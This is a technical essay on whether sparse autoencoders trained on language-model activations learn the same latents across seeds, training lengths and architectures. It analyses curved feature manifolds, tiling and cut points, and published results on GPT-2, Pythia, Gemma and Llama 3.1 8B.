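Agreement between seeds usually falls as $k$, the number of latents active at once, rises. Paulo and Belrose found this on Pythia, and Gerasimov and colleagues on GPT-2. Raising $k$ from 32 to 80 increased the unstable share of latents from 5.3% to 11.8% and reduced the stable share from 62% to 50%. It also raised the explained variance from 0.862 to 0.902, so a lower $k$ gives more agreement but worse reconstruction.

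However, a lower $k$ doesn't always improve agreement. Song and colleagues found the best agreement at $k = 20$ on Pythia, the lowest value they tried, but at $k = 80$ on Gemma 2 2B. In synthetic data with exactly 8 active directions per input, SAEs recovered the true directions best at $k = 8$, and recovery worsened faster below this value than above it. An SAE with too few active latents has to merge directions or leave some out, while one with too many has spare latents that can learn different directions in different runs.

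Paulo and Belrose use the effect of $k$, the number of active latents, to argue that absorption isn't the main reason seeds disagree. Absorption tends to get worse with fewer active latents and with longer training, but seeds agree more in both cases. Only a larger dictionary tends to worsen both absorption and disagreement between seeds. The argument is reasonable, but absorption could still explain the disagreement for particular latents, such as the frequent ones without a counterpart.

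### More training and more data

Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with different seeds agree more after longer training. This is expected, because an SAE that has trained only briefly still depends heavily on its starting weights. Gerasimov and colleagues varied training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable latents fell quickly at first and then levelled off at about 8%, while the share of stable latents kept rising, but more and more slowly.

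At 1 billion tokens the unstable share had already fallen to about 10%, and ten times as much training lowered it by only about two more percentage points. Longer training alone therefore seems unlikely to eliminate the remaining disagreement, at least for this SAE, which was trained on one layer of one small model.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked at much smaller amounts of data. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million activations and compared each one with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They applied Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, with these results on Gemma 2 2B:

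| Activations | BatchTopK latents shared with the reference | ReLU latents shared with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million activations and generally very close at 25 million. A researcher who stops training when reconstruction stops improving may therefore stop long before the latents have settled.

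Rough counterparts appeared much earlier than close ones. At 5 million activations, the encoder and decoder assignments already agreed on a partner for 66.6% of BatchTopK latents, but the mean decoder cosine was only 0.454. Agreement on a partner is weak evidence of shared meaning. In one ReLU pair with an average cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, the small-data latent fires on medical topics and the reference latent fires on mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with an average cosine above 0.8, both latents fire on comparatives, often followed by "than".

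These figures compare an SAE trained on little data with one trained on much more, so they don't measure agreement between seeds. Even if every SAE trained on 500 million activations learned the same latents, one trained on 5 million could still have different latents because it hadn't finished learning.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from more data and how much from more training steps. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of steps fixed, but also that they used each activation once, in batches of 2,048. At that batch size, 5 million activations are enough for about 2,400 steps and 500 million for about 244,000.

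They also prove that, as the amount of data grows, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of it learns the same directions as one trained on all of it. The theorem assumes that the best possible dictionary is unique up to the order of its latents, and that training finds it. Seed experiments call both assumptions into question, so the theorem gives no independent reason to expect that more data would make SAEs with different seeds learn the same directions.

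### When runs share a seed

Agreement between SAEs means less if they started from the same weights, as those trained by Ghosh and colleagues probably did. In two of their three example pairs of matched latents, the latent has the same index in both SAEs (2782 in one pair and 1507 in the other). Since the order of latents is arbitrary, this would be extremely unlikely if the dictionaries, which have thousands of latents, had been initialised independently. If the SAEs did share starting weights, some of their early agreement may be left over from initialisation, and SAEs with different seeds would agree less.

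The same problem affects Google's Gemma Scope collection, which many researchers use instead of training their own SAEs. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose therefore warn that the shared seed probably explains part of the success of a 2024 study by Balagansky and colleagues, which matched latents between adjacent layers of Gemma 2 models.

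Leask and colleagues also stitched together two Gemma Scope SAEs, but these had different dictionary sizes. Using the same seed doesn't necessarily give dictionaries of different sizes the same starting directions, so it is unclear whether their result is affected. To measure how much Gemma Scope's latents depend on the seed, a researcher would have to train at least one new SAE from different starting weights.

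## Why would a curved feature have no fixed cut points?

One place on a curve is exactly as good to cut as another when the feature varies around a circle and the data are spread evenly along it.

### Rotating every latent

Let $R$ rotate the plane of the circle by some angle. Take a trained SAE and apply $R$ to the encoder row $e_i$ and the decoder direction $d_i$ of every latent that fires on the circle, but leave its bias $b_i$ alone. A rotation doesn't change dot products or lengths, so

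$$\sigma\big((Re_i)\cdot(Rx) + b_i\big) = \sigma(e_i\cdot x + b_i), \qquad \|Rx - R\hat{x}\|_2^2 = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2$$

On the point $Rx$, the rotated SAE therefore has the same activations and the same error as the original SAE has on $x$ (assuming the decoder bias has no component in the plane). If the data lie evenly on the circle, $Rx$ is as common as $x$, so the average loss doesn't change. This works for every angle, so infinitely many SAEs have the same loss as the original.

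Matching latents can undo a reordering but not a rotation, because rotated latents have different directions and fire on different inputs. The loss doesn't determine the angle of rotation, so the angle depends on the starting weights and on chance events during training.

Quantization theory has a similar result. Quantization replaces a continuous distribution with a few representative points, chosen to minimise the average squared distance to the nearest one. *Optimal Quantization on Spherical Surfaces* (Roychowdhury, 2025) sketches a proof that the best $n$ points for a uniform circle are equally spaced and unique only up to rotation. An SAE isn't quite a quantizer, since its latents can overlap and fire at different strengths. The rotation argument above covers those cases too, but it doesn't show that the best SAE has equal tiles.

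A model may have many circular features. Michaud and colleagues assume in their analysis that features occupy perpendicular subspaces and that each latent serves only one feature. The loss is then a sum with one term per feature, so the latents on one circle can rotate together without affecting the terms for the others. Two SAEs could therefore, by chance, place their latents at the same points on one circle but at different points on another.

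### What could pin the cut points

Real data are never perfectly even, and any unevenness could make some cut points better than others. Roychowdhury shows that the best representative of a stretch of curve is the average position of the data in it, so representatives move towards dense regions.

But mild unevenness in the data only weakly determines where the tiling starts. Suppose the density is proportional to $1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos\theta$, so the data are three times as dense at the peak as at the opposite point on the circle. With two or more equal tiles, the average error is still the same for every rotation, because the error repeats from tile to tile and the effect of a single broad peak in the density averages out exactly. The SAE can still lower its loss by making tiles narrower where the data are dense, but with many tiles this has little effect on where the tiling starts.

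An open curve, such as the line of years, has ends. *Uniform distributions on curves and quantization* (Rosenblatt and Roychowdhury, 2018) proves that, for data spread evenly along a line segment, the only best set of $n$ points is the midpoints of $n$ equal tiles. This fixes every cut point in theory, but the ends have little influence on the middle in practice. If we lengthen each tile in the first half by a fraction $1/n$ and shorten each tile in the second half by the same amount, the middle cut point moves by half a tile, and the average squared distance to the tile midpoints rises by a fraction $3/n^2$. That is 4.7% for 8 tiles but only 0.5% for 24, and training may not reliably find such a small improvement.

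Corners have a stronger effect. On the boundary of an equilateral triangle, Rosenblatt and Roychowdhury find that the best sets of three to six points always have one point near each corner and the rest along the sides. For four points there are exactly three best sets, one for each side that can hold the extra point. A sharp bend in a feature manifold could hold a latent in place in the same way. Training runs with different seeds might still reach different solutions, but only a few would be possible.

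Clusters can fully determine how latents divide a curved feature if the number of latents suits them. If the weekdays are seven separate points and the SAE has seven latents, each day gets its own latent, and the exact position of the cut between two days doesn't matter. With three latents, the best division of seven equally spaced points around a circle has groups of two, two and three days, and seven such divisions are equally good. With more than seven latents, each day can have its own and the rest are surplus. Roychowdhury notes that surplus points in the corresponding quantization problem can go anywhere without changing the error.

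Studies disagree somewhat about how discrete the weekdays are. Gupta and colleagues found abrupt switches between days in Llama 3.1 8B. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations from one day to the next at layer 19 of the same model and reported smooth changes in the probabilities of the day names. The two results may be compatible, since Gupta and colleagues worked at an early layer and a probability can change smoothly even when the switch happens over a short stretch of the path between two days.

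The way people write numbers may supply further cut points. Bhalla and colleagues found latents for the decades and last digits of years, which suggests that decimal notation makes 1930 and 1940 better places to cut than 1933 and 1943. If so, the choice of where to cut the line of years is less arbitrary than its smooth shape suggests.

Other features can break the symmetry too. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real features aren't perpendicular, and that absorption violates their assumption that each latent serves only one feature. If the direction of some common feature leans towards one part of the circle, a latent pointing there may wrongly fire on that feature, so rotations that put a latent there have a higher loss. With thousands of features in superposition, an exact symmetry is unlikely. Different seeds can still produce different latents if many tilings have nearly the same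 loss and training stops at whichever is closest to its starting point.

### A toy circle

In the toy experiment of Michaud and colleagues, increasing the number of latents from 4 to 8 and then 24 shortened the arcs and slightly lowered the total loss. The loss could keep falling until the circle had dozens of latents, and for hollow spheres in higher dimensions it could keep falling until there were at least 10,000. The published plots show that SAEs can tile a circle, but they include only one SAE of each size, so they don't show whether another seed would have rotated the arcs.

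When the points also varied in distance from the origin, between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension of the feature, or four for a circle. The same thing happened with JumpReLU SAEs. Michaud and colleagues think the latents probably form a basis, with one latent for the positive direction and one for the negative direction of each axis. They consider varying distances more realistic, because a feature can be present more or less strongly.

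This may be because no single bias gives neat tiles at every distance from the centre. The half-width of a latent's arc is $\arccos(b/r)$ at distance 1 and $\arccos(b/(r\rho))$ at distance $\rho$, where $r$ is again the length of the encoder row and $-b$ the bias. If eight latents tile the circle at $\rho = 1$, each fires on an arc of 45°, so $b/r = \cos 22.5° \approx 0.92$. With the same bias, none of them fires at $\rho = 0.5$, and each fires on an arc of 125° at $\rho = 2$.

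If features do allow endless tiling, a few of them could occupy most of a dictionary. Michaud and colleagues model training as a division of latents among features. They assume that the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on a feature with $n$ latents falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, common features take up a growing share of the latents. In one simulation, where the most common feature was a manifold that allowed endless tiling and all others were discrete, an SAE with 100 million latents represented only 3 million features.

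Michaud and colleagues don't know whether this happens in practice. From firing rates in Gemma Scope SAEs, they very roughly estimate $\alpha$ at 0.5 to 0.7, while $\beta$ was about 0.05 for hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. Together, these values would be firmly in the bad range. But $\beta$ is effectively infinite for features whose strength varies, because their loss stops falling after a few latents.

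Michaud and colleagues also looked for tiling in real dictionaries. If many latents divided one low-dimensional feature finely, their decoder directions would be nearly identical. In some Gemma Scope SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a cosine above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour in the same dictionary. In the SAE they examined more closely, all of those neighbours were dead, meaning they didn't fire once in 250 million tokens. Many of the live latents in these pairs fire on single digits or letters. Michaud and colleagues wonder whether the SAE started to tile a manifold in these cases and some of the latents then died.

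This is evidence against very fine tiling of flat circles, but much weaker evidence against tiling in general, because a curve may also bend, or "ripple", through many dimensions, so that neighbouring tiles can have quite different directions. Michaud and colleagues mention this possibility but did not test it.

### How different would the shifted latents look?

A simple calculation, which is not a model of a trained SAE, illustrates when different cut points would make latents fail to match. It assumes $n$ equal tiles that don't overlap, with decoder directions that point at the tile centres.

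Suppose a second seed produces the same tiling shifted by half a tile, the largest possible shift. Each tile is $360°/n$ wide, so the nearest centre in the other dictionary is $180°/n$ away. On a circle, the cosine between the two decoder directions is

$$\cos(180°/n)$$

The firing ranges of the two latents overlap by half a tile and together cover one and a half tiles, so their intersection over union is one third, however many tiles there are.

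Now take a curve that bends through eight dimensions instead of two:

$$x(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\cos\theta,\, \sin\theta,\, \cos 2\theta,\, \sin 2\theta,\, \cos 3\theta,\, \sin 3\theta,\, \cos 4\theta,\, \sin 4\theta\big)$$

Every point on it has length 1, and the cosine between two points an angle $\Delta$ apart is

$$s(\Delta) = \tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4}\cos(j\Delta)$$

The symmetry argument applies here too, because adding a constant to $\theta$ rotates each pair of coordinates and leaves the curve as a whole in place. But similarity falls much faster along this curve than around a circle:

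| Tiles | Half-tile shift | Cosine on the circle | Cosine on the bending curve | Overlap of firing ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 22.5° | 0.92 | 0.50 | 1/3 |
| 24 | 7.5° | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1/3 |

With only 4 tiles, the cosine on the circle is 0.71 and the overlap is again one third.

On the circle, every pair of latents passes the usual cutoff of 0.7, although most of the inputs a pair covers activate only one of its two latents. A seed study based on decoder cosines would therefore show perfect agreement and miss the difference in cut points. Encoder rows that point at the tile centres would pass the same test. A typical shift is smaller than this one, and if the shift is random, the average overlap is about 0.62.

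On the bending curve, 8 tiles give a miss and 24 give a match. The cosine falls below 0.7 when the shift exceeds about 17°, which would happen about a quarter of the time if the 8-tile pattern were shifted at random. All eight latents share the same shift, so they would match or fail together. With 11 or more tiles, no shift is large enough to cause a miss.

The cosine of 0.50 doesn't depend much on exactly where the decoders point. If each points at the average of its tile instead of the centre, the cosine rises to 0.61, which is still too low to count as a match.

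Latents that go unmatched in this way also reconstruct the curve poorly. A half-tile shift puts a latent's nearest counterpart at the edge of its tile, so if the two have a low cosine, the latent reconstructs that edge badly. If each latent fires at its best strength, 8 tiles explain about 70% of the squared length of points on the bending curve, and 24 tiles explain about 96%. Clean tiles that reconstruct the curve well are therefore close enough together to have counterparts in every run, and only a coarse tiling of a sharply bending curve leaves latents unmatched.

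### Eight tiles against twelve

SAEs of different sizes may divide the same circle into different numbers of tiles. For example, a small SAE might use 8 tiles and a large one 12. We can link two latents when their cosine similarity exceeds 0.7, as Leask and colleagues did for GPT-2.

This cutoff allows an angle of up to 45.6°, so each small-SAE latent links to every large-SAE latent within a range of about 91°. The centres of neighbouring small-SAE tiles are 45° apart, so their ranges overlap by about 46°. The large SAE has a tile centre every 30°, so at least one always falls in the overlap and links the two neighbours. Continuing around the circle joins all 20 latents into one group, whatever the shift between the two tilings.

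Such a group resembles the tangled groups that Leask and colleagues found between real dictionaries, although all of it comes from a single feature.

On the bending curve, the shift changes how the two SAEs appear to be related. If one centre in each SAE is at 0°, four latents of the small SAE link to one large-SAE latent each and the other four link to two each, which looks like feature splitting. Rotating the large SAE by 7.5° gives each of the eight small-SAE latents exactly one counterpart and leaves four large-SAE latents with none. The cosine rule would classify those four as novel, although only the position of the cuts has changed.

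### Capture, shattering and dilution

Tiling isn't the only way to represent a feature manifold. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three regimes, which they call capture, shattering and dilution.

In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the subspace that contains the manifold, and the same group reconstructs every point on it. Formally, an SAE captures a manifold to precision $\varepsilon$ if there is a set $S$ of at most $k$ latents such that

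$$\Big\|x - \sum_{i\in S} f_i(x)\,d_i\Big\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ on the manifold}$$

where $k$ is the dimension of the subspace. A circle has $k = 2$ although a single angle locates a point on it. (A circle around the origin actually needs at least three latents, because activations can't be negative.) The basis solution that Michaud and colleagues describe is a case of capture.

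In shattering, the latents divide the manifold into separate stretches, with one latent, or very few, for each. The number of latents depends on the manifold's length, and moving along it switches one latent off and the next one on. The 8-tile and 24-tile examples are pure shattering.

In dilution, several latents fire at each point, and the active set changes gradually along the manifold. Many latents cover the same stretch, and no small group accounts for the whole manifold. There are often at least ten times as many latents as dimensions in the subspace.

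Bhalla and colleagues tell the regimes apart by fitting an Ising model, a model from statistical physics, to the record of which latents fire. For each pair of latents it estimates a coupling, which is positive if the two tend to fire together and negative if one tends to exclude the other, after accounting for the remaining latents. For a group of latents, they then average the signs of the couplings:

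| Regime | Number of latents in the group | Signs of the couplings |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | About $k$ | Mostly positive |
| Shattering | Far more than $k$ | Mostly negative |
| Dilution | Far more than $k$ | Mixed |

### The synthetic test

To see when each regime occurs, Bhalla and colleagues generated data from 48 known manifolds. They used eight shapes, including circles, spheres, tori, helices and line segments, with six variants of each. Each manifold lay in its own randomly oriented subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four manifolds, chosen at random. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, of which between 3 and 25 were active at once.

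Each manifold's score was how much of it remained in the reconstruction when all latents were switched off except the few whose decoder directions best explained the manifold. The score was highest with about 4 active latents and fell with fewer or more. With more active latents, many redundant ones fired at each point, which is called dilution.

The other two regimes are harder to recognise in these results. Bhalla and colleagues call the SAEs with the fewest active latents shattered, but they also describe those SAEs' latents as broadly shared, which doesn't fit their definition of shattering as separate tiles. The peak at 4 active latents is also odd as evidence of capture. The shapes need about 2.6 dimensions each on average, so four manifolds at once need about ten coordinates, but an SAE with 4 active latents has only one latent per manifold.

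The couplings fit the definition of capture better. They separated most cleanly into one block per manifold when about 8 to 16 latents were active, roughly the number that capture would require. This suggests that an SAE needs enough active latents to supply every coordinate, but not so many that they become redundant. The experiment varied the number of active latents, not the seed, so it doesn't measure how often two runs produce different tilings.

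### Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues trained their Llama 3.1 8B SAEs on the layer 19 residual stream. They used dictionaries of 32,768 or 65,536 latents and analysed only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. They collected activations for nine features, including temperature, age, colour, weekday, year and text formality, mostly with simple templates such as "They are {age} years old."

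As Bhalla and colleagues let more latents contribute to a manifold, the explained variance kept rising well past the manifold's dimension before it levelled off. If the SAEs had captured these features, the explained variance would have levelled off at about that dimension. They conclude that current SAEs are in the dilution regime.

The slow rise is good evidence against capture, at least on average over features and architectures. It doesn't distinguish dilution from shattering, because shattering also takes many latents. Other evidence favors dilution. Bhalla and colleagues report that the couplings within groups have mixed signs, and that several latents respond to overlapping stretches of the years. But many latents respond to a single weekday, which looks more like shattering. Dilution may therefore describe the typical feature but not every feature.

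Dilution blurs the cut points. Each latent has its own range, and neighbouring ranges can shift or change width while others compensate, so there are more ways to represent the same curve than by rotating a set of equal tiles. This could make latents easier or harder to match across runs. Redundant latents lie close together, so each is easier to match with some latent in another run. But each may also fire on other features, and another run might combine those features differently.

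### Capture leaves a choice of basis

An SAE that captured every manifold would have no cut points to disagree about, but two runs could still choose different axes for the same subspace. If the columns of $D$ are the decoder directions of the group and $z$ holds their activations, then for any rotation $Q$

$$Dz = (DQ)(Q^{\top}z)$$

The directions in $DQ$ span the same subspace and give the same reconstruction. Bhalla and colleagues also prove that an idealised encoder achieves capture if some group of latents spans the subspace exactly, the dictionary's directions differ enough from each other, and reconstruction is good. The theorem depends only on the span, so it doesn't single out one basis.

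Since activations can't be negative, an SAE would need two latents per axis, one for each direction, as in the solution Michaud and colleagues describe. The L1 penalty for a single point depends on the choice of axes, so sparsity could favour some axes if the data are spread unevenly. If the data are spread evenly in all directions, the average penalty is the same for every rotation of the axes, and the symmetry argument applies again.

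For a circle, this freedom hardly affects the match count. The worst rotation is 45°, and each of the four latents still has a counterpart at a cosine of 0.71. In four dimensions, one basis can be rotated so that every new axis has a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 with every old one, for example

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1,1,1,1),\quad \tfrac{1}{2}(1,-1,1,-1),\quad \tfrac{1}{2}(1,1,-1,-1),\quad \tfrac{1}{2}(1,-1,-1,1)$$

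Two SAEs with these bases would each use eight latents, cover the same subspace and reconstruct the feature equally well. At a cutoff of 0.7, none of the eight latents in one SAE would have a counterpart in the other.

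## Does the architecture decide where the cuts fall?

When several tilings or bases represent a feature about equally well, the architecture may still make some of them more likely to be learned. Runs of one architecture could then learn the same latents across seeds, while runs of another learn different ones. For example, every L1 run might cut the years at 1930 and 1960, while every TopK run cuts them at 1940 and 1970. There is decent evidence about how well latents match across seeds within an architecture, but very little about how well they match between architectures.

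### Agreement within an architecture

Gerasimov and colleagues compared five types of SAE on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. One of them, HierarchicalTopK, trains a single dictionary to reconstruct activations well at several numbers of active latents.

| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
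| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

With about the same number of active latents (62 and 64), almost none of the L1 SAE's latents are unstable, compared with nearly 10% of the TopK SAE's. But the L1 SAE also explains less variance, so it may be more stable only because it leaves out the parts of the activations that are hard to represent consistently.

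Comparing rows with similar explained variance is a better test of this. The L1 SAE needs 91 active latents to explain nearly as much variance as the TopK SAE does with 32, but 0.6% of its latents are unstable, compared with 5.3% for the TopK SAE. In TopK SAEs, having more active latents is associated with less agreement, so neither sparsity nor reconstruction quality explains the L1 SAE's greater stability.

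JumpReLU is more stable than TopK mainly when many latents are active, because TopK becomes less stable as that number rises while JumpReLU barely changes. With 93 active latents, JumpReLU explains as much variance as TopK with 80 and has about a third as many unstable latents. With 29, it is hardly more stable than TopK with 32 and explains less variance.

Explained variance may also make the L1 dictionary look worse than it is, because an L1 penalty pushes activations below their proper size. Suppose the L1 SAE had the same reconstructions as the TopK SAE with 64 active latents, except that each was 26% too short. If the remaining error is at right angles to the reconstruction, explained variance would fall to

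$$0.892 \times (1 - 0.26^2) \approx 0.83$$

which is the whole gap. The real shrinkage may be smaller. Holding the decoder directions fixed and refitting the activations would show how much of the gap comes from the directions themselves.

L1 SAEs also seem to settle earlier in training. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, ReLU latents matched the reference SAE after far less data than BatchTopK latents did. But faster settling can't be the full explanation either, because the TopK SAE still had far more unstable latents even after ten times the usual training.

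Paulo and Belrose found the same ordering on GPT-2 with their stricter matching rule. ReLU SAEs and Gated SAEs, both trained with an L1 penalty, had more overlap across seeds than TopK SAEs, even after they controlled for sparsity. (A Gated SAE computes separately whether a latent fires and how strongly.) Two groups with different matching rules agree that L1 training is more consistent, at least on GPT-2. I would not generalize much further, because the L1 SAEs in *PhysSAE* had near-chance agreement. The training objective can matter too. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes SAEs that learned different latents from different seeds when their only reconstruction goal was to preserve the model's output.

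### Why might an L1 penalty help?

JumpReLU SAEs have fewer unstable latents than TopK SAEs with equal reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose point out that the SAE loss has many local optima, and suggest that TopK makes this worse because it is discontinuous. A tiny change in the input can push a latent out of the top $k$ and set its activation to zero. But JumpReLU is also discontinuous, since an activation drops to zero at the threshold.

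Another possible reason is that the L1 penalty can differ between dictionaries that have the same TopK loss. Suppose the data are points on the unit circle between 30° and 60°, and two latents fire on each point. Decoder directions at 0° and 90° can reconstruct every point exactly, as can directions at 30° and 60° or any other pair that encloses the arc. All these pairs have zero TopK loss, so the starting weights could determine which one the SAE learns. For the point at 45°, however, the two activations add up to 1.41 with the pair at 0° and 90° and 1.04 with the pair at 30° and 60°. Among these pairs, the one at 30° and 60° has the lowest L1 penalty over the arc, which could lead an L1 SAE to end up near it from any seed.

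Penalising the number of active latents wouldn't help here, because every pair uses two. *AbsTopK* (2025) proves that ReLU corresponds to an L1 penalty, while TopK and JumpReLU correspond to penalties on the number of active latents. By this reasoning, JumpReLU should be no more stable than TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that their JumpReLU SAEs may be stable partly because of an "L1-style" term in the loss. If so, JumpReLU SAEs trained with the usual penalty on the number of active latents might be less stable.

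HierarchicalTopK has no L1 penalty, but the same example suggests why it could be more stable than TopK. Suppose the SAE must also reconstruct well with only one active latent. For the point at 45°, one latent from the wide pair recovers half of the squared length and one from the narrow pair recovers 93%, so the extra requirement rules out the wide pair.

### Half-spaces and competition

An architecture could also affect the cuts by limiting which inputs a latent can fire on. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, describe an encoder's nonlinearity as a projection. The encoder first computes a list of scores $v$, one per latent, and then moves to the nearest list in an allowed set $\mathcal{S}$:

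$$\Pi_{\mathcal{S}}(v) = \arg\min_{\pi \in \mathcal{S}} \|\pi - v\|_2^2$$

For ReLU, $\mathcal{S}$ contains every list without negative entries, so each score can be handled separately. TopK also limits each list to at most $k$ non-zero entries, so whether one latent fires depends on the scores of the others.

A ReLU latent fires on a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A JumpReLU latent does too, with the boundary moved to its threshold. Hindupur and colleagues describe the region where a TopK latent fires as a union of hyperpyramids, which are wedges that spread out from a point. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) add in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that this region can consist of several separate pieces.

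A flat boundary crosses a straight line at most once, so if a model represented age along a straight line, a ReLU latent could fire on everyone over 40 but not only on people between 40 and 50. A TopK latent can fire on only a middle range because it competes with other latents. For example, let $t$ run from 0 to 1 along the line, and give three latents the scores $1-t$, $0.7$ and $t$. With $k=1$, the second latent fires only when $t$ is between 0.3 and 0.7. With ReLU, all three latents fire along almost the entire line. If the line bends, a flat boundary can separate the bend from the rest, so a ReLU latent can also fire on only a middle range.

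Competition also changes how an SAE handles a feature that varies in strength. Such variation stopped Michaud and colleagues' ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs from tiling a circle. Suppose that only the highest-scoring of eight latents can fire, and that their encoder rows are evenly spaced around the circle and equal in length, with no biases. Doubling a point's distance from the origin doubles all eight scores and leaves their order unchanged, so each latent fires on the same 45° of the circle at every distance. TopK SAEs might therefore tile features that ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs represent with a basis, though Michaud and colleagues didn't test this.

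In a real TopK SAE, latents for all features compete for the same $k$ places. A latent for the 1940s might fire on "1949" in a sentence with few strong features but not in one with many. Zhang and colleagues call this rank interference. A TopK latent's cut points can therefore move with the surrounding text, even after training.

Hindupur and colleagues conclude that SAE architectures aren't interchangeable. ReLU and JumpReLU suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate from the rest. TopK suits concepts that differ in direction and each need the same number of latents. In experiments ranging from toy models to real activations, SAEs failed to recover concepts that didn't fit their architecture's assumptions. This is evidence that architectures differ in what they can isolate, but it doesn't establish that they cut the same curve in different places.

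The shape of the firing region also doesn't seem to determine stability. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) explains that researchers convert a trained BatchTopK SAE into a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold for all latents. The latents then fire on half-spaces, and their decoder directions don't change. Yet BatchTopK has almost exactly the same share of unstable latents as TopK. How latents compete during training probably matters more than the shape of their firing regions afterwards.

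### Weekdays and years in Llama 3.1 8B

For several SAE architectures, Bhalla and colleagues sampled points throughout the space spanned by the three main directions in which weekday activations vary, and coloured each point by the most active latent. Different latents were most active around different days. The borders between these regions differed by architecture, and TopK's regions were angular while L1's were separated by straight lines, as Hindupur and colleagues' account would suggest.

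However, these maps are weaker evidence for that account than they look. Colouring each point by its strongest latent makes latents compete whatever the architecture. A ReLU SAE and a TopK SAE with identical weights would produce the same map, because the latent with the largest positive score is always among the top $k$. The differences between the maps must therefore come from the learned weights. Either the architecture or the seed may have led to those weights, and Bhalla and colleagues list only one SAE for each configuration. Many of the sampled points also lie away from any activation that Llama produces, so the borders there don't affect how the SAE divides real weekdays.

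Most of Bhalla and colleagues' SAEs had some latents for a year's decade and others for its final digit, rather than one architecture cutting by decade and another by final digit. A latent for the 1940s and one for the final digit 7 can together identify 1947. Ten latents of each kind could distinguish all 100 years of a century, which would take 100 latents if each year had its own.

Llama's tokenizer probably explains much of this. It splits numbers into groups of up to three digits, so "1947" becomes "194" followed by "7". Bhalla and colleagues took the activation at the last token, which is the year's final digit, and the token before it identifies the decade. If this is the reason, the cuts at 1940 and 1950 come from the tokenizer, and any architecture that reconstructs the activations well would tend to find them. But the individual latents overlap and change gradually, and Bhalla and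 colleagues don't report whether corresponding decade latents begin and end at the same years in different SAEs.

### Matching latents across architectures

There is little direct evidence on whether two architectures learn the same latents. Bhalla and colleagues compared their SAEs using optimal transport, a looser form of one-to-one matching that can split a latent among several partners. They found that decoder directions aligned weakly, and that activations on random data showed only slightly more consistent structure. Alignment was strong when they compared activations on one manifold at a time.

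They conclude that SAEs share the geometry of a manifold even when their individual latents differ. Some of this agreement is unavoidable because, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper, an SAE that reconstructs a manifold well has to preserve its geometry. Shared geometry doesn't show that the latents have the same cut points. The weak alignment between decoder directions is also hard to interpret without comparing different seeds of the same architecture. If two TopK SAEs with different seeds matched on 75% of their latents, and a TopK and a JumpReLU SAE matched on 73%, changing the architecture would have added almost nothing to the disagreement.

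One informal study, posted on a forum, does include such a comparison. It used SAEs with 12,288 latents on layer 8 of GPT-2 and counted latents whose nearest neighbour in the other SAE passed a cosine cutoff. The results depended on the training text:

| What differed between the two SAEs | Web text | Simple children's stories |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 55% | 56% |
| Architecture (TopK, BatchTopK or JumpReLU) | 54–60% | 43–45% |
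| Active latents (16 against 64) | 43% | 33% |

Changing the architecture made no more difference than changing the seed on web text, but it made more difference than the seed on children's stories. Changing the training text had a much larger effect than either, leaving only 6% to 29% of latents with a match.

These figures suggest that the choice among TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU isn't the main source of disagreement, but they come from very few runs. The SAEs with different architectures also appear to have shared a seed, so common starting weights may have raised their overlap. The study reports JumpReLU results for web text, but its list of training runs includes JumpReLU SAEs only for the children's stories. It also didn't compare any of these architectures with L1 SAEs, which differ most from TopK in stability.

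Benchmarks with known features don't answer this question either. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs had nearly identical scores for detecting the true features of synthetic data, but two SAEs can have the same score and still recover different features. If each recovers a fraction $p$ of the true features, the fraction recovered by both must be at least $2p-1$. That guarantees that both recover the same 80% of the true features when $p = 0.9$, but guarantees no overlap when $p = 0.5$.

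To separate the effect of architecture from that of the seed, a study would need several seeds of each architecture, with similar sparsity and reconstruction. It could record where each latent starts and stops firing along a curve such as the one for years. If architecture decides where the cuts fall, the cut points should vary less between seeds of one architecture than between architectures.

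## How much of the disagreement do arbitrary cut points explain?

Bhalla and colleagues hypothesize, in a short note on known weaknesses of SAEs, that two SAEs can disagree without either being wrong. When a concept lies along a manifold, several tilings or bases can represent the same geometry, so different starting weights may produce "different but equally valid decompositions". Paulo and Belrose had suggested something similar for nonlinear features. Neither group tested the idea. Bhalla and colleagues didn't compare seeds in their experiments, and Paulo and Belrose mention the possibility only when discussing earlier work.

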